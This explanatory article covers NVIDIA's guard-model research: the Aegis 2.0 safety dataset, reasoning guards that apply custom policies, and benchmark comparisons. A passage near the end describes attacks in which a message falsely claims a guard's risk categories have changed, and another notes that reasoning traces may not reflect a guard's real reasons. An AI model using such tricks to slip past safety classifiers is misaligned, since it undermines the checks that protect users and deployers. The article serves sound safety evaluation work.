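The full dataset has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with responses. The prompts come from four existing collections, including one of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model that often complied with harmful requests, wrote 12,168 of the responses. To add examples of good behavior, the researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write the other 5,200, all refusals or attempts to redirect the user.

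The public version is slightly smaller, with 33,416 samples, according to Mindgard's *AI Safety Datasets*. NVIDIA now also calls it Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2.

Ghosh and colleagues report that 12 annotators made 86,736 annotations, with at least three per sample and about 74% agreement. The first Aegis paper gives the same figures, so they may be out of date. At three per sample, the 29,048 human-labeled samples would also need at least 87,144 annotations, slightly more than the reported total.

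To save effort, annotators gave each exchange a single label. If they judged it safe, the label applied to both the prompt and the response. If they judged it unsafe, the researchers labeled the prompt unsafe, but the response might have been a safe refusal. They used a "jury" of three language models (Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B) to label the response by majority vote.

The researchers chose these three models, and the prompt they received, by comparing their verdicts on 2,000 samples with those of WildGuard, a competing guard model. Using WildGuard's labels directly would have caused licensing problems. But because the researchers chose a jury that agrees with WildGuard, it probably shares some of WildGuard's mistakes, and they did not test it against human labels for responses when selecting it.

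The data is also mainly in English, all 12 annotators lived in the United States, and nearly every harmful response came from Mistral 7B. A guard trained on this data may do worse in other languages or on the more polished output of newer models. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on English and on one response model, as well as possible bias among the annotators and the jury.

### How good were the guard models?

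Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Aegis 2.0 and compared the resulting model with other guard models on four tests. The scores are harmfulness F1. The Aegis model shown is the best version, which was also trained on CantTalkAboutThis.

| Test | Aegis | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.721 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 0.816 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
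| WildGuardTest, responses | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.754 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.862 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.790 | 0.828 |

The paper gives Llama Guard's average as 0.764, but the model's four scores average 0.790, which reduces the Aegis model's lead from 0.052 to 0.026. The averages understate how well Aegis did against WildGuard, because WildGuardTest and XSTest were both within WildGuard's domain. Aegis was well ahead on the OpenAI test, which was outside both models' domains.

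The jury labels made the largest difference. In a version without the refusals or the fine-grained categories, replacing the jury's labels with labels for the whole exchange cut the average from 0.787 to 0.653. Nearly all of the drop was on responses, where F1 fell to just over 0.5, because the model had learned to treat refusals of harmful prompts as harmful. Some of the jury's benefit may come from imitating WildGuard, whose developers also supplied labels for the response tests, but the model clearly needed separate labels for responses.

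The evidence for the fine-grained categories is weaker. When the training data had no added refusals, listing these categories in the guard's instructions raised the average score from 0.787 to 0.803. With the refusals included, the model did slightly better with the core list alone, scoring 0.813 compared with 0.808. The extra categories did not reliably improve decisions, though they may still help an application explain them.

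### Adding topic-following data

A chatbot that stays on topic and a guard model must both check messages against written rules. CantTalkAboutThis has different rules for each scenario, so training on it might teach a guard to apply the rules in its instructions instead of memorizing one list of harms. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training a guard on both that dataset and their safety data, then evaluating it on four categories outside its training taxonomy.

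| New category | Aegis only | Aegis and CantTalkAboutThis |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| NSFW (sexual or otherwise inappropriate) image requests | 0.699 | 0.772 |

F1 improved in every category, although the average on the four standard tests rose only from 0.808 to 0.816. The categories were not entirely new, since the training taxonomy already included unauthorized advice and sexual content. A model had also generated the advice prompts. The mixed model trained with full descriptions of each category, while the standard Aegis model saw only their names, so some of the gain may come from practice with detailed rules about harm rather than from the topic-following data. The results were still promising enough for researchers to combine the two kinds of data again in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025),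 which trained guards to reason before giving a verdict.

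## Guard models that reason about a written policy, 2025 to 2026

A guard model usually learns one safety taxonomy, but the organization that deploys it may have different rules. A game studio may want characters who use slurs, and a prosecutor's office may need an assistant that describes violent crimes in detail. A guard trained to flag slurs and graphic violence will block both unless it can put a custom policy, meaning rules the deployer supplies at run time, ahead of its training.

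In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien tested whether guards follow custom policies better if they first write a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a decision before giving its verdict. Researchers outside NVIDIA had already built such a guard, GuardReasoner, so the three focused on how much reasoning and training data a guard like this needs.

### Teaching a guard to explain its verdicts

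The researchers started with the labeled examples in WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. For each example, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, the taxonomy, the conversation and the correct labels, and told it to write a reasoning trace explaining why the labels were right. They read 100 traces and commonly found repetition, overthinking and references to the labels, which the traces were not supposed to mention. They removed faulty traces with pattern-matching rules and a language-model judge, generated replacements, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a trace followed by a verdict.

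Because DeepSeek-R1 was given the label, its traces are justifications for a verdict, not the reasoning that led to it. If a label was wrong, the trace probably contains a justification for the wrong verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check whether the traces were correct, and they warn that the finished guards' traces may also contain errors. A guard's trace therefore gives an operator a plausible explanation of why it blocked a message, but that may not be the real reason.

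### What reasoning improved

The researchers used two tests of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and protection against prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions). CoSA has five settings where the usual safety rules may not apply, including game development, film production and a public prosecutor's office.

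The table gives average harmfulness F1 for versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on WildGuardMix. The last four rows are for experiments described below.

| Guard | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full traces, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
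| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On standard tests, the gain from reasoning is small and comes mostly from two of the nine scores. On custom policies, the gain comes almost entirely from CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. CoSA's game-development score rose most, from 0.720 to 0.865. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 0.822 on CoSA before any guard training, so ordinary guard training did not improve its score there, but training on reasoning traces did.

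Reasoning brought little or no benefit on DynaGuardrail. The paper reports average scores of 0.871 without reasoning and 0.876 with it, but the non-reasoning guard's four category scores average 0.885, which would mean reasoning made the guard slightly worse.

The paper also overstates its case when it cites WildGuard's score of 0.688 on custom policies as a sign of the limits of guards that don't reason. WildGuard's prompt has no place for a policy, so the model never received the rules it was supposed to apply. The Aegis 2.0 guard, which doesn't reason either but takes the policy as input, scored 0.832. Giving a guard the policy therefore seems to matter much more than having it reason about the policy.

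The researchers also added topic-following data, CantTalkAboutThis with traces from DeepSeek-R1, to the training data of the 5,000-example guard, which raised its custom-policy score from 0.871 to 0.893. The same addition raised the one-sentence guard's score from 0.854 to 0.876, about level with the guard that wrote full traces but was trained without this data. This may be the paper's most useful result, since short traces take much less compute to generate.

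The findings carried over only partly to a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning raised its average on standard tests from 0.807 to 0.830, but its custom-policy score barely changed, from 0.831 to 0.834. Its F1 score for the ban on tax advice fell from 0.874 to 0.745. NVIDIA later built its reasoning guards on this model.

### Paying for reasoning only when it helps

A full trace averaged about 300 tokens and a one-sentence trace about 15. On a server with eight A100 chips, a guard that didn't reason took 0.019 seconds per message. Full traces increased this by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and one-sentence traces by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds. These are averages for messages processed in batches, so a single message could take longer.

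Dual-mode training lets a developer turn reasoning on or off for each request. The researchers split the training data in half at random and trained the model to write a reasoning trace for one half and only a verdict for the other. A marker at the start of each prompt told the model which to do, and developers use the same marker at run time.

With reasoning off, the dual-mode guard scored 0.847 on standard tests, compared with 0.832 for the guard trained without reasoning traces. Turning reasoning on did not improve the score. Most of the gain on standard tests therefore comes from training on traces and does not require the guard to generate them in use. On custom policies, turning reasoning on raised the score from 0.855 to 0.868. The researchers suggest leaving reasoning off when the taxonomy is the one used in training, and turning it on when the rules are new.

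### How little data is enough?

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning guards need far fewer examples than guards that don't reason. A guard trained on 5,000 examples did match one trained on all of WildGuardMix, but the researchers never trained a non-reasoning guard on 5,000 examples, so the result might only show that WildGuardMix is larger than any guard needs.

They also report that 500 examples were enough to come within 3% of the full dataset's performance, with an F1 of 0.828 on standard tests. That guard went through its examples 50 times instead of the usual five. With the usual five passes, 500 examples gave an average F1 of only 0.746, below the 0.774 that Llama 3.1 8B scored with no guard training. Fifty passes through 500 examples is as much training as five passes through 5,000, so the method may save on labels and traces, but it saved no computing time in this case.

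The researchers then looked for the examples that would be most useful for training the guard. They ran a trained guard four times on each example in WildGuardMix. It was right all four times on 85% of them. They classed an example as difficult if the guard got it right two or three times. Training again with extra copies of the difficult examples raised the average score on standard tests by about half a percentage point.

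Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples did not improve the guards' overall performance. The researchers used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. The best run raised the score on one test by 1% but lowered the overall average by 1.1%, and guards trained this way tended to miss more harmful content.

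The failure may be specific to NVIDIA's setup. *GuardReasoner-Omni* describes a guard that also learned from traces and was then trained with GRPO on examples it judged inconsistently. Its F1 rose by about one point on both prompts and responses. A penalty for long traces, applied only when the guard's verdict was correct, cut its average output from about 280 tokens to 177.

Sreedhar and his co-authors list other limits. All the traces came from one teacher model, the two models they trained were small, and all the data was in English.

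### From the paper to NVIDIA's products

NVIDIA released Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B in November 2025 and lists *Safety Through Reasoning* as the paper to cite for it. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the model is a version of Gemma 3 4B trained on one-sentence reasoning traces for about 36,000 examples from Aegis 2.0 and CantTalkAboutThis. Developers can turn its reasoning on or off. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* covers its use in NeMo Guardrails.

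In one of NVIDIA's examples, the policy bars a technical-support chatbot from giving financial advice. A user thanks the bot for help with a printer and asks which stocks to buy. The guard labels the message "harmful", which here means only that it breaks the policy. An application that logs such verdicts would need to separate them from real safety incidents.

The next guard, Nemotron 3 Content Safety, came out in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, it can classify an image together with text and supports nine languages, but it uses the fixed Aegis 2.0 taxonomy and has no custom-policy mode.

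Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, combines the two and appears to be NVIDIA's latest guard model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), on which Sreedhar is third of five authors, describes its development. The model supports 12 languages and again has 4 billion parameters. Citing the 2025 paper, the team included topic-following data to teach the model to apply custom policies.

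NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) includes an example in which a user asks about supplements to lower cholesterol. The request would be unsafe under the default taxonomy, but the guard accepts it because the custom policy allows general health advice. Only a few sentences of the sample trace address this question, and more of it is about whether to print a line about a response that doesn't exist. Traces like this make the guard slower and give an auditor little useful information.

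Based on NVIDIA's own scores, reasoning now seems to help less with custom policies. The figures for Nemotron 3.5 are plain averages of NVIDIA's scores for each policy.

| Guard | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 4B, reasoning off | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning 4B, reasoning on | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning on | 0.87 | 0.83 |

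The averages for Nemotron 3.5 hide large gains and losses from reasoning, which raised its score for game development from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered its score for film production from 0.86 to 0.73. Singh and colleagues say that reasoning does "not uniformly improve F1" and recommend it mainly for audits and policy review. The newer guard may score lower on CoSA because it added images and languages without a larger model, though CoSA scores in the 2025 paper varied enough between runs that the drop could be partly chance.

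With reasoning off, the Nemotron 3.5 guard takes 33 milliseconds on average to check a text message against a custom policy. Documents are its main source of false alarms. In one test, it flagged 6% of the harmless scanned pages and forms, perhaps because they resemble private records.

### Tests by other researchers

Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B scored in the middle of the field in outside tests on standard benchmarks. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on responses from five datasets, each with its own taxonomy. The Nemotron model averaged an F1 of 0.836, level with NVIDIA's older 8B guard but below GuardReasoner 3B (0.858) and WildGuard (0.863). In *GuardReasoner-Omni*'s tests, it scored 0.800 on prompts and 0.711 on responses, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 4B scored 0.843 and 0.785 in the better of its two settings for each task.

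Both teams were promoting their own guards, but their rankings broadly agree with NVIDIA's results. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard also beat Nemotron 3.5 on standard English tests, by 0.04 on prompts and 0.03 on responses.

These tests don't measure how well a guard applies unfamiliar rules, which NVIDIA's reasoning guards are mainly built to do. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard keeps its fixed taxonomy even when its prompt contains another policy, so it would probably do less well with unfamiliar rules. Nemotron 3.5 averaged 0.85 across DynaGuardrail and CoSA, compared with 0.83 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 in NVIDIA's tests.

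The training method has some independent support. *DynaGuard* (2025), a separate project from the DynaGuardrail test, found that training on many different written policies improved a guard, and that adding reasoning data improved it further. But researchers do not yet agree on what such a guard should do. *SafePyramid* (2026) points out that guards handle user-written policies in very different ways, and that some tests use rules like "Never use emojis", which concern instruction following more than safety.

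### Where guards still fail

Guard models still have difficulty with rules written for a particular profession. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 real policies from sources such as bar associations and financial regulators, and used language models to write examples that broke or obeyed them. They tested 19 guards, including two from the first Aegis project, which Sreedhar did not work on. The table shows F1 scores for the stricter Aegis guard and for the best guard in each field.

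| Field | Aegis Defensive | Best of 19 guards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.856 | 0.891 |
| Finance | 0.754 | 0.904 |
| Education | 0.676 | 0.800 |
| Code generation | 0.635 | 0.640 |
| Law | 0.521 | 0.802 |

Aegis Defensive caught only 36% of violations in the legal domain. The results don't include NVIDIA's reasoning guards, which might do better with the relevant policy in their prompts. Nobody seems to have tested those guards on professional rules like these, apart from the bans on financial and tax advice in DynaGuardrail.

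Kang and colleagues also found that all the guards were vulnerable to attacks. In one type, the message includes a false statement that the guard's risk categories have changed. Guards built for custom policies could be especially vulnerable to this because they are trained to apply new rules and receive the policy and the user's message in a single prompt. NVIDIA's published scores do not appear to measure this risk.

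Giving a guard the full policy does not always help either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its moderation rules. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's complete policy did not close the gap. General models made good use of the policy, and the best, Gemini 3.5, reached 0.60.

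Only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, so these scores are rough. Llama Guard 4 is also a weak guard in general, with an F1 of 0.628 on text prompts in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, where NVIDIA's model scored 0.800. The result still suggests that safety training can make a model worse at following someone else's rules.

A deployer could use a general model as the guard instead, but it would usually be slower. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, took about 1.2 seconds per post with text and images when given the full policy. Nemotron 3.5 takes 76 milliseconds for a message with an image, though on different hardware and without a custom policy.
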